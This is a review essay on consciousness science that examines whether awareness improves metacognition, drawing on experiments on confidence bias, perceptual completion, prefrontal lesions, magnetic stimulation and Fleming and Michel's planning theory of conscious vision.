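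The researchers tried to bias people's answers towards "long" in one half of the experiment and towards "short" in the other, using a different method for each of three groups. One group saw lines with arrowheads at the ends, which make a line look longer or shorter depending on which way they point (the Müller-Lyer illusion). A second group lost five points for one kind of mistake and one point for the other. The third group saw three times as many lines longer than the reference as shorter ones, or the reverse, and the researchers told them so.

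The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, people gave their answer and their confidence with a single key press, and in the second they rated their confidence after answering. The researchers analysed data from 204 of the 245 participants. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, with the first version before the slash and the second after it. The effect on confidence is the shift in the length at which people were least sure.

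| Source of bias | Effect on choices | Effect on reproduced length | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 0.79 / 1.00 | 1.22 / 1.13 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.72 / 1.51 | −0.31 / 0.13 | 0.61 / 0.42 |
| Unequal frequencies | 1.16 / 1.19 | −0.10 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.57 |

All three methods changed people's choices, but only the illusion changed the lengths they reproduced. Across both versions combined, the reproduction data were about 12 times as likely if the penalties had no effect as if they had one, and about 7 times as likely for the frequencies. The penalties and frequencies shifted confidence, apparently without changing how the lines looked.

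In the group with unequal frequencies, this is sensible, because someone who knows that long lines are three times as common has good reason to be surer of "long". The effect of the penalties is more surprising, because they carry no information about which answer is right. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues describe the bias as leaking into confidence, but some of the shift could still be good judgement. Suppose a woman will lose five points for a wrong "long" and one point for a wrong "short". To lose as few points as possible, she should say "long" only when she is more than five-sixths sure of it. If she is 80% sure that a line is long, she should therefore say "short". She thinks this answer has only a 20% chance of being right, so she reports low confidence. Without the penalties, she would have said "long" and been fairly confident. The lines she is least sure about are now longer than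 before, and people's confidence shifted in the same direction in the experiment. On this interpretation, her confidence is accurate, but it is confidence in an answer that she chose partly to avoid the larger penalty.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues propose comparing how far a bias shifts people's choices with how far it shifts their confidence. The illusion affected confidence more than choices, while the penalties and frequencies affected choices more. If this pattern is general, it could help distinguish biases that change how things look from biases that change only what people say. So far, the proposal is based on an exploratory analysis of one illusion. Many of the participants were psychology students who probably knew the illusion, and they may have corrected for it when choosing but not when rating their confidence.

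Michel could reply that these are shifts in the level of confidence, and that he relies on efficiency. The researchers also checked efficiency, and the illusion didn't affect it. In the first version of the experiment, though, people who saw long and short lines at unequal frequencies had clearly higher efficiency when long lines were more common. The evidence for this was weak in the second version, and nobody has a good explanation for why it should matter which length was more common.

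The illusion creates a further difficulty for metacognition scores. They compare people's answers with the true stimulus, which may differ from what people saw. A man who sees a line as longer than the reference, and confidently says so, is describing his experience faithfully. If the line is really shorter, the experimenter records a confident error, and the man's insight seems poor. This breaks the last condition in Michel's imaginary world, even though nothing is wrong with the man's awareness or self-knowledge.

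### Lines with missing middles

People also see things that the brain has filled in. There are no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but nobody notices a hole in their vision. In earlier experiments, people trusted the filled-in part of a pattern even more than an identical pattern they could really see. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026), in *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, tested whether people are as trusting when the brain fills in part of an object that is hidden behind something else.

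The experiments used four kinds of line: a complete line, one with its middle cut out, one with its middle hidden behind a white disc, and an illusory line that people see running between two black discs. In the most direct of three online experiments, 55 people saw two lines in turn and judged whether the middle of each continued the line or lay at right angles to it. They then chose which of their two answers they trusted more.

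People said that the middle lay at right angles 66% of the time when it was simply missing, but only 34% of the time when it was hidden and 18% for the illusory line, so they mostly saw those last two as continuous. Yet they trusted their answers about all three equally. They preferred their answers about the complete line about nine times out of ten. In another of the experiments, people judged the tilt of a partly hidden line as accurately as that of a complete one, but they were less confident.

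An experimenter could not have used confidence alone to tell the line that people usually saw as continuous from the one they usually saw as broken. Low confidence was reasonable, because none of the three lines had a visible middle to judge. Baykan and colleagues conclude that people become less confident when they are aware that something is missing, which they never are at the blind spot. If they are right, confidence here reflects awareness of the disc or the gap, not of the completed line.

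### How much of a scene do people see?

Researchers have also used metacognition to test whether people consciously see more than they can report. Someone who glances at a ring of letters feels that she sees them all, but a few seconds later she can name only some of them. If she is asked within a fraction of a second, she does better, because a brief, detailed trace called iconic memory remains. Some theorists, including Block, think she experienced all the letters and then lost most of them. Others think the sense of detail is an illusion.

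Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, reasoned that if people are as conscious of what is in iconic memory as of what is in working memory, they should be equally good at judging the accuracy of their answers from each. Their study was a registered report, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Participants saw a ring of coloured letters for a quarter of a second. Either a quarter of a second or eight seconds later, the name of one letter appeared, and they clicked where that letter had been and rated their confidence. The ring gained a letter after each right answer and lost one after each mistake, which kept accuracy close to 50% at both delays.

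The 101 people in the analysis could handle more letters at the short delay, as expected. But their confidence predicted their accuracy better at the long delay. The researchers had also predicted that people would be more confident at the short delay, as the inflation account suggests, but people were less confident.

Comay and colleagues take the first of these differences as evidence against the rich view of experience, with several reservations. People at the long delay had eight seconds to think about the letters, which might improve their insight regardless of what they had seen. At the short delay, people's confidence still predicted their accuracy better than chance. A defender of Block can also say that the extra letters were conscious but inaccessible to metacognition, a possibility that the third condition in Michel's list rules out by assumption.

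Michel answers this worry by pointing out that much of ordinary life depends on trusting people who say they don't experience something. An optometrist, for example, has to believe a patient who says he sees nothing on the left. But Michel allows that such reports may be less reliable when people aren't paying attention, and he advises researchers who worry about this to avoid subjective reports in those cases. The letters in a ring are arguably such a case, since nobody can attend closely to all of them in a quarter of a second. The experiment is good evidence about insight into fleeting memories but much weaker evidence about how rich experience is.

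### When asking for confidence changes the answer

The way researchers collect confidence ratings can also change them. Michel recommends collecting the answer and the confidence rating together, so that people don't forget what they saw before they rate their confidence. He thinks this would largely remove the insight into unseen digits that Charles and colleagues found.

In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) found that people were less accurate when they reported their confidence and their answer in a single response. Students saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and said which contained more, taking as long as they liked to answer. In some blocks they chose between "left" and "right", and in others between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". In the first experiment, they got 78% right with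 two options and 75% with four. In the second, they got 79% and 71%, and rating confidence after the answer did not lower accuracy (80%).

Choosing among four buttons might itself be harder. To test this, the researchers made half of the participants in a third experiment wait 4.5 seconds before the buttons appeared, which gave them time to decide first. With this delay, the four buttons did not hurt performance, so the problem seems to be judging the dots and one's own confidence at the same time. Double and Birney suspect that thinking about confidence draws attention to other things, such as how good one usually is at the task.

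If experimenters ask for confidence at once, they may make the first-order judgement worse, but if they ask later, people have time to forget the stimulus or reconsider it. Running an experiment both ways is a sensible precaution. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues did this, and confidence shifted in both versions.

### Using confidence with care

Michel compares confidence to a seismometer, which would be useless in his New York office but works well in a quiet place. Researchers should likewise remove other influences on confidence where they can and equalise the rest. When they compare aware and unaware perception, they should match accuracy, penalties and the frequency of each stimulus. The overall level of confidence is harder to match because masks probably lower it, and Michel admits there is no good remedy yet for its effect on the efficiency score.

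Unconscious perception should reduce insight mostly by making people unsure of right answers, whereas seeing things that aren't there should reduce it by making them sure of wrong ones. GY doesn't fit this neatly. In his blind field he mainly bet high on more of his errors, though he made so few errors that a small change in his betting would show up most among them.

Confidence can still be a good measure of metacognition, but testing the claim that awareness improves metacognition requires a separate measure of awareness. Reproduction is a promising one. People could adjust a patch of stripes until it looked as faint as the one they had just seen, in two conditions where they identified the tilt equally well. If the stripes looked clearer in one condition and people's confidence tracked their accuracy better there, that would support the claim without using confidence to measure awareness.

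## Does damage to metacognition damage awareness?

Most of the experiments so far varied what people were aware of and measured the effect on their metacognition. Researchers can work in the opposite direction by testing whether people whose metacognition was impaired by brain damage also have impaired awareness.

If the constitution claim is true, damage to the relevant kind of metacognition must damage awareness. If awareness only supports metacognition, by giving it better information, damage to metacognition can ruin people's judgements about their own accuracy without changing what they see.

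Evidence from brain damage can refute the constitution claim more easily than it can confirm it. A patient who had lost both metacognition and awareness would fit the claim, but a single lesion could also cause both losses by damaging two neighbouring systems or weakening a signal that both depend on.

### Patients with prefrontal damage

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven people who had lost tissue from the front of the prefrontal cortex in operations for tumours or epilepsy. The comparison groups were eleven people who had had similar operations on the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and nineteen healthy volunteers. In one task, participants saw two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds, said which held more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A computer kept adjusting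 the difference between the circles so that everyone was about equally accurate. In a second task, participants studied a list of words, picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs, and rated their confidence in the same way.

| | Prefrontal patients | Temporal lobe patients | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about dots | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence about dots | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
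| Metacognitive efficiency, dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Metacognitive efficiency, words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients compared the dots as well as the other participants and were about as confident overall, but their confidence was only about half as informative about whether they were right. Their confidence about the words was as informative as normal, so they understood how to use the confidence scale.

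The dots were bright white on black and stayed on the screen for most of a second, so these patients very probably saw them normally. If they did, awareness is not the same as judging how likely one is to be right. But Fleming and colleagues didn't ask how clearly anyone saw the dots, and they note that their study wasn't designed to investigate visibility. The group was also small, the lesions extended beyond the region of interest, and the difference from the temporal lobe patients was borderline significant.

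In 2009, Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues showed prefrontal patients a figure followed by a mask and asked them about its visibility. According to Kozuch (2013), in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, the patients needed a gap between figure and mask about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people did to report seeing the figure. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, explain that Del Cul's group modelled this with two routes, one gathering evidence for identifying the figure and the other for reporting that it was visible. Damage to the reporting route would reduce people's reports of seeing the figure more than their ability to identify it.

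This looks like a loss of awareness, but a stricter standard for saying "I saw it" would have the same effect. Suppose each extra 10 milliseconds before the mask adds 0.5 to a person's evidence that a figure was there. Someone who raises her standard by 1 will need 20 more milliseconds, even if the figure looks the same to her as before. In 2019, Colás and colleagues found a shift of this kind in patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the region. The patients directed their attention to places on a screen normally but were more cautious about reporting what they saw.

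The patients tested in 2009 reported lower visibility and those tested in 2014 had poorer insight, but neither study measured both at matched accuracy. The kind of insight a patient has lost also matters. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, describe patients with damage near the midline of the prefrontal cortex who were poor at predicting whether they would recognise a word but normal at judging afterwards whether they had remembered correctly. Patients with damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex showed the opposite pattern with faces.

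### The dispute over magnetic stimulation

Researchers can also briefly disrupt the prefrontal cortex of healthy people with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp delivers magnetic pulses that interfere with activity in the tissue beneath. One rapid pattern of pulses, theta-burst stimulation, is thought to dampen activity in a region for up to 20 minutes. People can therefore do a task after the pulses stop, without being distracted by the noise and facial twitching.

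In 2010, Rounis, Lau and colleagues applied this pattern of stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides in 20 people, with sham stimulation for comparison. A square and a diamond flashed on either side of a screen for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People said which shape was on which side and whether the display was "clear" or "unclear" compared with the others they had seen. The researchers adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. Real stimulation lowered meta-d′ relative to d′ by about 0.4 more than the sham did. Other researchers later simulated participants to match these results. In the simulation, d′ stayed at about 1.7 while meta-d′ fell from 1.56 to 1.17, so efficiency dropped from about 0.92 to 0.68.

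Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried twice to replicate this. They replaced the sham with real pulses to the top of the head, because prefrontal stimulation makes the face twitch, so people can easily tell it from a sham. They also asked for confidence ratings instead of clarity ratings. In the first experiment, they divided 90 volunteers into five groups, each stimulated at a different site. They then excluded 37, mostly for hit or false-alarm rates below 5% or above 95%, where the formulas behind meta-d′ become unreliable. With 12 people left in each of the two key groups, the effect of prefrontal stimulation was +0.06, compared with the −0.4 that Rounis and colleagues had found.

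The second experiment had 27 participants, 17 of whom remained after exclusions. Their meta-d′ relative to d′ rose by 0.07 on average after prefrontal stimulation. Seven people's scores changed by 0.4 or more, four up and three down, but six of the seven also changed a good deal after stimulation of the top of the head. These changes probably reflect the day-to-day variation in scores that Rahnev found more than any effect of stimulating the prefrontal cortex.

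When Bor and colleagues put the excluded participants back into the analysis, their first experiment did show a significant difference in the expected direction. They dismissed it as an artefact of unreliable scores, noting that it came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group.

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, disagreed. They simulated 1,000 experiments like the first one in which stimulation really impaired metacognition, and 1,000 in which it did nothing. Excluding people barely changed the rate of false positives (4.6% without exclusions, 4.8% with them). They then counted how often a significant result disappeared after exclusions, as it had for Bor and colleagues. This happened in 8.9% of the experiments with a real effect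 and 2.9% of those without. Someone who started out undecided should therefore believe in the effect with a probability of

0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) = 75%.

On this reasoning, the failed replication supports the original finding.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, Bor and colleagues got their significant result from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and so reaches significance more easily. The simulations used a test equivalent to a two-tailed one, under which the actual result (p = .074) would not have been significant. Second, the 75% leaves out the second experiment's null result. By the simulations' figures, that result had a probability of about 69% if the effect was real and 92% if it wasn't, so including it lowers the 75% to about 70%.

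Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Ruby et al*, replied that they had excluded people because meta-d′ stops measuring metacognition at extreme rates, regardless of the effect on false positives. They also reported that the difference disappeared when they estimated meta-d′ in other ways, even with everyone included (p = .65 with Fleming's HMeta-d, for example). They rejected a starting probability of 50%, partly because Rahnev and colleagues had since found that stimulating two prefrontal regions improved people's metacognition.

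Ruby and colleagues calculated that an experiment like the original, with 20 people and no exclusions, would detect an effect of the reported size only about 31% of the time. This estimate may be the most useful result of the exchange, and neither side disputes it very directly. It implies that a single positive result from such an experiment and a single failure to repeat it are both weak evidence.

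Later tests have not settled the question. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, stimulated each person's prefrontal, parietal and somatosensory cortex in separate weekly sessions, with the somatosensory cortex as the control. Stimulation affected neither clarity ratings nor efficiency in the original task. With illusory shapes, which people see when notched discs mark the corners, prefrontal stimulation did lower efficiency. Martin and colleagues had expected a larger effect with these shapes because seeing them depends more on expectations. But they could analyse only 21 of the 33 people who finished, and the pandemic kept them from reaching their planned sample. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function* reports a positive result with faces, from an experiment that used brain scans to choose where to stimulate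 each person.

The location within the prefrontal cortex also matters. Friedemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev in which stimulating the dorsolateral region lowered people's confidence overall, while stimulating the front of the prefrontal cortex changed how well confidence tracked accuracy. That fits the findings from Fleming's patients, whose damage was at the front. Lesions in monkeys also suggest that the functions are localised. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that macaques need the upper dorsolateral region to judge their own memories, but not the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes.

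Even a reliable effect of stimulation would be hard to interpret. Rounis and colleagues calculated meta-d′ from clarity ratings, so a lower score could mean that people's experience had become a worse guide to the shapes, or only that they rated its clarity less consistently. Bor and colleagues avoided clarity ratings, but a drop in their scores would not have been evidence about experience.

### Kozuch's argument from people who still see

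Kozuch looks for large effects of prefrontal damage on awareness. If a higher-order theory is true, some part of the brain must produce the higher-order states that make perceptions conscious. Many theorists place these states in the prefrontal cortex, because monitoring and planning depend on it. Destroying part of the area that produces them should leave gaps in a person's experience, and destroying all of it should cause something like blindness. Kozuch argues that no prefrontal patient has reported anything like this.

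The best evidence comes from a time when surgeons removed much more of the frontal lobes than they do today. In 1949, Heath and colleagues examined 23 psychiatric patients before and after surgeons removed various prefrontal areas on both sides. They tested acuity with eye charts and looked for blind spots by moving small white objects in front of a black screen in a candlelit room. They found no loss of acuity, colour vision or visual field, and none of the patients said their experience had changed. Wilder Penfield and Joseph Evans described two patients who had lost most of the prefrontal cortex on one side. One was Penfield's sister, whom he would have known well enough to notice a change. Both patients had trouble planning, but not seeing. Richard Brickner's patient lost a large part of the prefrontal cortex on both sides and became childlike and boastful, but he too never mentioned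 seeing differently.

Kozuch, however, considers the 20-millisecond deficit in Del Cul's study minor, since it only makes a figure that is already hard to see slightly harder to see.

The eye charts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they test first-order judgements, and GY could make many of those about things he said he didn't see. More importantly, no prefrontal patient in Kozuch's survey complained of any loss of sight. Someone with damaged self-monitoring might fail to notice a loss, and Kozuch accepts that people who lose half of their visual field sometimes don't notice until a doctor tests them. But this possibility doesn't help a higher-order theorist much. If a patient sincerely says that she sees as well as before, she presumably still represents herself as seeing, so the higher-order states that the theory requires have survived the surgery.

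Defenders of higher-order theories then have to explain how the higher-order states survived. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested that several areas might produce them, so that one can fail without any loss of experience. Kozuch answers that the spare area would have to duplicate nearly everything the lost one did. Visual experience seems very rich, and it is hard to see why evolution would duplicate so many higher-order states. This is a good argument against a theory like Rosenthal's, in which higher-order thoughts repeat the content of each conscious state. It is weaker against Lau's theory, because duplicating pointers would take few resources.

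Lau and Rosenthal proposed that the healthy side of the brain can take over from the damaged one. They cited recordings in which patients with damage on one side showed more activity on the other when they answered correctly. Kozuch replied that adults rarely recover a lost function completely. The patients in his survey still had serious trouble with planning and self-control, so it would be odd if only their higher-order states had recovered.

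The lesions may also have been incomplete. Even Brickner's surgeon left the areas for language and movement, and most other patients kept much more. Lau and Rosenthal mention an unpublished patient of the neuroscientist Robert Knight who had large lesions on both sides and barely responded to anything. But unresponsive people may still be aware. Some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, lie silent with their eyes open. One who recovered said she had followed conversations but had "nothing to say".

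*A little history goes a long way* describes more drastic lesions in monkeys. Nakamura and Mishkin removed the frontal and parietal cortex on one side of the brain and cut off visual information to those areas on the other. The monkeys then behaved as if blind, although their visual cortex was intact. This suggests that the visual cortex can't produce normal visual behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex is necessary, because the parietal cortex was missing too. The monkeys had also lost the ability to respond to what was in front of them, so the result can't separate a loss of awareness from a loss of discrimination. *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* cites removal of prefrontal areas on both sides in people without any impairment of consciousness.

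The most promising reply distinguishes explicit confidence from automatic reality monitoring. A theorist like Lau can accept that Fleming's patients had lost much of their ability to judge their own accuracy, but say that the discriminator, which monitors reality, was intact. Friedemann and colleagues give some support to this division by associating the front and sides of the prefrontal cortex with explicit confidence, and areas further back and nearer the midline with uncertainty signals that may operate without awareness. On this view, Del Cul's patients might have had slight damage to the discriminator, causing it to treat faint signals as noise.

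This reply implies that evidence about confidence ratings can't directly support the theory, because if people can lose half of their metacognitive efficiency and still see normally, confidence is at most a by-product of whatever makes perception conscious. The theory must also identify a lesion that would severely impair awareness. Kozuch says that his argument has less force against theories with simple higher-order states, since those states might not need the prefrontal cortex. But a theorist who places the mechanism outside the prefrontal cortex should say where it is, because otherwise no lesion could count against the theory.

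### Can there be experience with no monitoring of it?

Awareness may not need monitoring. In *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, Block defends the view that consciousness is a biological state of the brain. He holds that a conscious experience often leads to thoughts about having it, but that those thoughts are effects of consciousness, not part of it. If he is right, damage to a person's ability to form them should leave the experience intact, which is what Kozuch believes the surgical cases show.

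One of Block's examples is GK, a patient with a parietal lobe injury. GK could identify a single object on either side, but when there was one on each side, he said he didn't see the one on the left. Brain scans showed that when the object he said he didn't see was a face, an area that normally responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing it. Block raises the possibility that GK had an experience of the face that he couldn't know about.

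A higher-order theorist will describe the same scan as showing an unconscious representation of a face. GK's denial fits both descriptions, and asking him more questions could not decide between them, because Block suggests that GK has an experience he cannot access. Michel's point about the optometrist is also a reason to believe GK.

Block's argument from children, which he extends to infants, avoids this difficulty because nobody doubts that a three-year-old sees. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues let young children find out what was in a tube, either by looking through a window or by reaching inside. When they took the tube away and asked the children how they knew what it held, the answers were close to random. Older autistic children, who plainly have experiences, can also find it hard to think about mental states. Block allows that these children may have some metacognition, but he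 argues that at every age we have better reason to believe that they have experiences than that they think about them.

This is evidence against theories in which awareness requires a thought such as "I am seeing a spoon", though a child might have that thought at the time and be unable to recall it when asked. It is much weaker evidence against reality monitoring theories, because sorting a signal as real rather than imagined doesn't require a concept of seeing. A child who can't say how she knew about the spoon may still have had no doubt that it was really there.

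## Do other functions have a better claim than metacognition?

Even if awareness improves people's judgements of their own accuracy, it may improve other abilities just as much. Metacognition would then be one benefit among several, and there would be little reason to call it *the* function. A fair comparison would test, for each candidate function, whether being aware of something changes what a person can do with information about it when the information is equally good.

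Thorat and Chopra, who report GY's matched bets, searched the literature for experiments that answer this question. They accepted designs that matched accuracy, as well as designs in which the effect was the opposite of what weaker information would produce. Their main evidence came from only three experiments: one on attention, one on GY's betting, and one in which awareness made no detectable difference.

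### Ignoring a distraction

Attentional control is the ability to direct attention according to one's goals and keep it away from everything else. In 2006, Tsushima and colleagues asked people to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while dots irrelevant to the task moved in the background. On some trials all the dots moved randomly, and on others a percentage of them, called the coherence, moved in the same direction.

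People identified the digits well when the motion was random. Their performance dropped sharply at 5% motion coherence, but at 20% it was about as good as with random motion. So weak motion distracted people more than strong motion did.

In a separate test, people could tell which way the dots were moving at the higher coherence levels but not at 5%. The same group had earlier found, with very similar dots, that people didn't notice coherent motion at 5% and detected it no better than chance. When Tsushima and colleagues lowered the contrast of the dots, people needed more coherence to see the direction, and the drop in performance also moved to a higher coherence. The dots were therefore most distracting just below the point where people could see their direction, whatever the physical strength of the motion.

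In brain scans, activity in an area that responds to motion peaked at around 5% coherence, while the lateral prefrontal cortex was fairly quiet. With stronger motion, prefrontal activity rose and activity in the motion area fell. Tsushima and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex suppresses only distractions strong enough to engage it.

This is a clever result because the weaker signal had the larger effect, so the unseen motion can't have been too weak to do anything. But the seen motion was also stronger than the unseen motion, and a simple filter could produce the same pattern. Suppose motion at 5% coherence produces a signal of 1, motion at 20% produces a signal of 4, and a filter blocks 90% of any signal above 2. The distraction will be 1 at 5% and 0.4 at 20%. If people also become aware of motion at a signal strength of about 2, awareness and control will appear together without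 either helping the other. Thorat and Chopra accept that stronger evidence might recruit control in this way. The tests of whether people could see the motion were also separate from the digit task, and people looking for digits may miss motion they could easily identify if asked.

Lin and Murray found something similar in 2015 with cues that kept appearing in the same place. Visible cues stopped speeding up people's responses there, and people later showed a bias against that place, as if they had learned to suppress it. Invisible cues kept speeding up responses. However, the visible and invisible cues were physically different, and the researchers chose the "invisible" group because it did not do significantly better than chance on a separate test, so some people in it may still have seen something.

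### Acting against an impulse

A stricter test of control is to have people do the opposite of what a stimulus prompts them to do. In the psychologist Larry Jacoby's procedure, people are shown a word such as "referee" and then asked to complete "ref..." with any other word. They do this easily if they noticed "referee", but if it flashed by too quickly to notice, they write it more often than chance would predict. Fleming and Michel, who have proposed a theory of what conscious vision is for, count this among the clearest evidence that flexible control needs awareness. But a word that flashes by unnoticed also leaves a weaker trace, so here too the weaker trace could explain the result instead of the lack of awareness.

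In 2008, Persaud and Cowey tried the same idea with GY. They showed him a grating in the upper or lower part of his visual field and told him to name the opposite position. He could do this in his sighted field, but in his blind field he tended to name the grating's actual position, and he did so more often as its contrast increased.

Thorat and Chopra leave this experiment out of their main evidence. Persaud and Cowey had chosen the contrasts to make the two fields equally difficult, but when GY only had to say where the grating was, he was right 95% of the time in the sighted field and 64% in the blind field. Nobody measured his accuracy on this task at the lower contrasts, so no pair of conditions is known to be equally difficult.

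The exclusion is reasonable, but the result is harder to dismiss than it appears from the figures. If the blind field gives GY the right position 64% of the time, he would name the correct opposite position 64% of the time by applying the rule to whichever position came to mind. Instead, he was wrong more often than right, and he did worse with clearer gratings. Poor information alone doesn't explain those errors, but it could in combination with a habit, if a little information is enough to trigger the automatic answer and following the rule takes more. Dimming the gratings in the sighted field until GY could locate only 64% of them would test this. If he still followed the rule, the difference between the two fields would be much harder to attribute to signal strength.

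Healthy volunteers show the same reversal. In a 2021 experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues, a cue appeared for 17 milliseconds and people had to respond to the location opposite it. They did worse than chance on trials where they said they hadn't seen the cue, and better than chance when they were more aware of it. In a 1997 study, McCormick told people that a target would usually appear opposite a cue. They identified the target faster there if they reported seeing the cue, but faster at the cue's own location if they didn't. In both experiments, the trials on which people saw the cue were probably also the ones on which their brains had registered it best. Stronger processing of the cue, rather than awareness of it, could therefore explain both results, and their consistency doesn't rule this out.

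### Holding something in mind

Many researchers think that people can keep something in working memory only if they consciously perceived it. According to global workspace theory, the brain's response to an unconscious stimulus normally fades within moments. Several experiments have found that people remember things they rated as unseen, but critics suspect that those people set a strict standard for rating something as "seen".

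Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, avoided this dispute by asking whether *more* confidence goes with better memory when accuracy is equal. They relied on the positive evidence bias, in which people give too little weight to evidence against their answer when judging their confidence, and used a method similar to that of Koizumi and colleagues (2015). Fifteen people judged the tilt of stripes shown in visual noise for 33 milliseconds. In one version, the stripes and the noise both had half the contrast they had in the other. The ratio of stripes to noise was the same, so the tilt should have been equally easy to judge.

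People were more confident about the high-contrast version, but their d′ was about the same. The data were about nine times as likely if contrast had no effect on d′ as if it had an effect like the one in earlier work. The same people then had to remember the tilt of one or three patterns for seven seconds and say whether a clearly visible pattern matched. High contrast didn't improve their memory or make them more confident in it.

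This result is evidence against a large benefit to memory, but it is only weak evidence against a small one. The researchers chose fifteen people because that was enough to detect the change in confidence, but it may not be enough to detect a small memory benefit. Each person did about 120 memory trials per version. If people got about 79% right, the average difference in d′ between the versions would have a standard error of nearly 0.1. A real advantage of 0.2, equivalent to going from 79% to 82% correct, would then reach statistical significance only about half the time.

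The manipulation was also mild. People could partly see the stripes in both versions and were somewhat surer about one of them, so the experiment doesn't show that they could remember stripes they were wholly unaware of. And it uses confidence as a stand-in for awareness. If higher contrast mostly made people more willing to say "I'm fairly sure", we shouldn't expect it to help their memory.

The same caution applies to metacognition. Making people more confident changes their metacognitive bias, and there is no particular reason to expect this to improve any other ability. The result would matter more for the improvement claim if people who *saw* the stripes more clearly, at equal accuracy, remembered them no better.

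### Planning

Fleming and Michel's own theory is that conscious vision serves planning, and their argument starts from how slow it is. In an experiment by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, people watched a stream of short lines in which the first pair was slightly out of line. When a later pair, up to 450 milliseconds after the stream began, was out of line in the opposite direction, the two displacements cancelled out, and people's accuracy about the first fell from 75% to chance. Fleming and Michel infer that people weren't yet conscious of the first pair when the later one appeared, since otherwise the later pair would have come too late to change what they saw. From this and similar effects, they estimate that conscious vision often lags about 350 to 400 milliseconds behind the world.

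People can take less than 150 milliseconds to move their eyes to whichever of two pictures contains an animal. Fleming and Michel conclude that fast reactions depend on unconscious vision, and that conscious vision must be useful for something slower.

They then ask which animals can be slow and still survive. Water scatters light, so a fish often doesn't notice a predator until the predator is a body length or two away, and then it has to dart off at once. Animals on land can see roughly a hundred times as far, which gives them time to compare escape routes. In computer simulations by Mugan and MacIver, prey that planned its route survived more often than prey that followed habits, and planning helped most in moderately cluttered surroundings. Fleming and Michel therefore suggest that visual consciousness evolved after vertebrates moved onto land, about 400 million years ago.

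Metacognition comes into the theory because planning creates two problems. An animal that imagines a predator leaping over a fence has to distinguish this from seeing one leap, which is called reality monitoring. It also has to decide when to stop looking and settle on one view of what is there. Fleming and Michel think that a mechanism for judging the reliability of perception solves both problems, and that people are conscious of whatever it classifies as real. The brain can then reuse the mechanism to produce explicit confidence, such as ratings of one's own answers. If they are right, planning is less a rival to metacognition than an explanation of what one kind of metacognition is for.

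Other researchers published 34 commentaries on this theory in June 2026, and several dispute its first step. Phillips argues that people may become conscious of something quickly, in a provisional form that the brain soon revises. Lachter and colleagues had found that people were better at telling whether a target had preceded a mask when they answered quickly than when they answered slowly. They may have briefly seen the target and then lost awareness of it. Fleming and Michel can reply that the fast answers came from unconscious vision, but whether they did is what is in dispute.

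They also argue against fast models of awareness. When a dot appears on the left and then on the right, it seems to glide between the two places. If people saw the dot arrive first and experienced the motion afterwards, they should respond sooner to its arrival than to its passing the midpoint, but they don't. Turner et al. reply that in some fast models the brain updates its estimate of the whole sequence as information comes in, so these models also predict equal response times. They consider the question of speed still open.

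Other commentators accept the theory's account of planning but doubt that consciousness has much to do with it. Fleming and Michel think that the rapid simulations an animal runs while planning are mostly unconscious, and that consciousness supplies the stable picture of the world in which they take place. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, reply that unconscious planning of this kind probably doesn't exist. Perceptual consciousness must then serve either conscious planning or some other function, and they think it is the latter. By contrast, Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, think that planning, reality monitoring and deciding when to stop looking can all happen without consciousness, which might leave consciousness with nothing to do.

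The evolutionary argument also has problems. Browning and Veit (2026), in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, accept that conscious vision is too slow for escaping an ambush, but point out that animals make many slower decisions, such as when to move to another feeding patch or where to shelter. A fish could use conscious vision for those. Fish also hear, smell and sense vibrations well beyond the distance they can see, so if a long sensory range makes planning worthwhile, they may have had that range before any animal lived on land. Suddendorf and Redshaw, in *Peeking ahead in space and time*, add that planning and reality monitoring develop relatively late in children. Since nobody doubts that toddlers see, Fleming and Michel need to mean something simpler by those words than developmental psychologists do. In their reply, Fleming and Michel discuss the other senses and the behaviour of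 fish, and maintain that we can learn a good deal about what consciousness is for from the range of an animal's senses.

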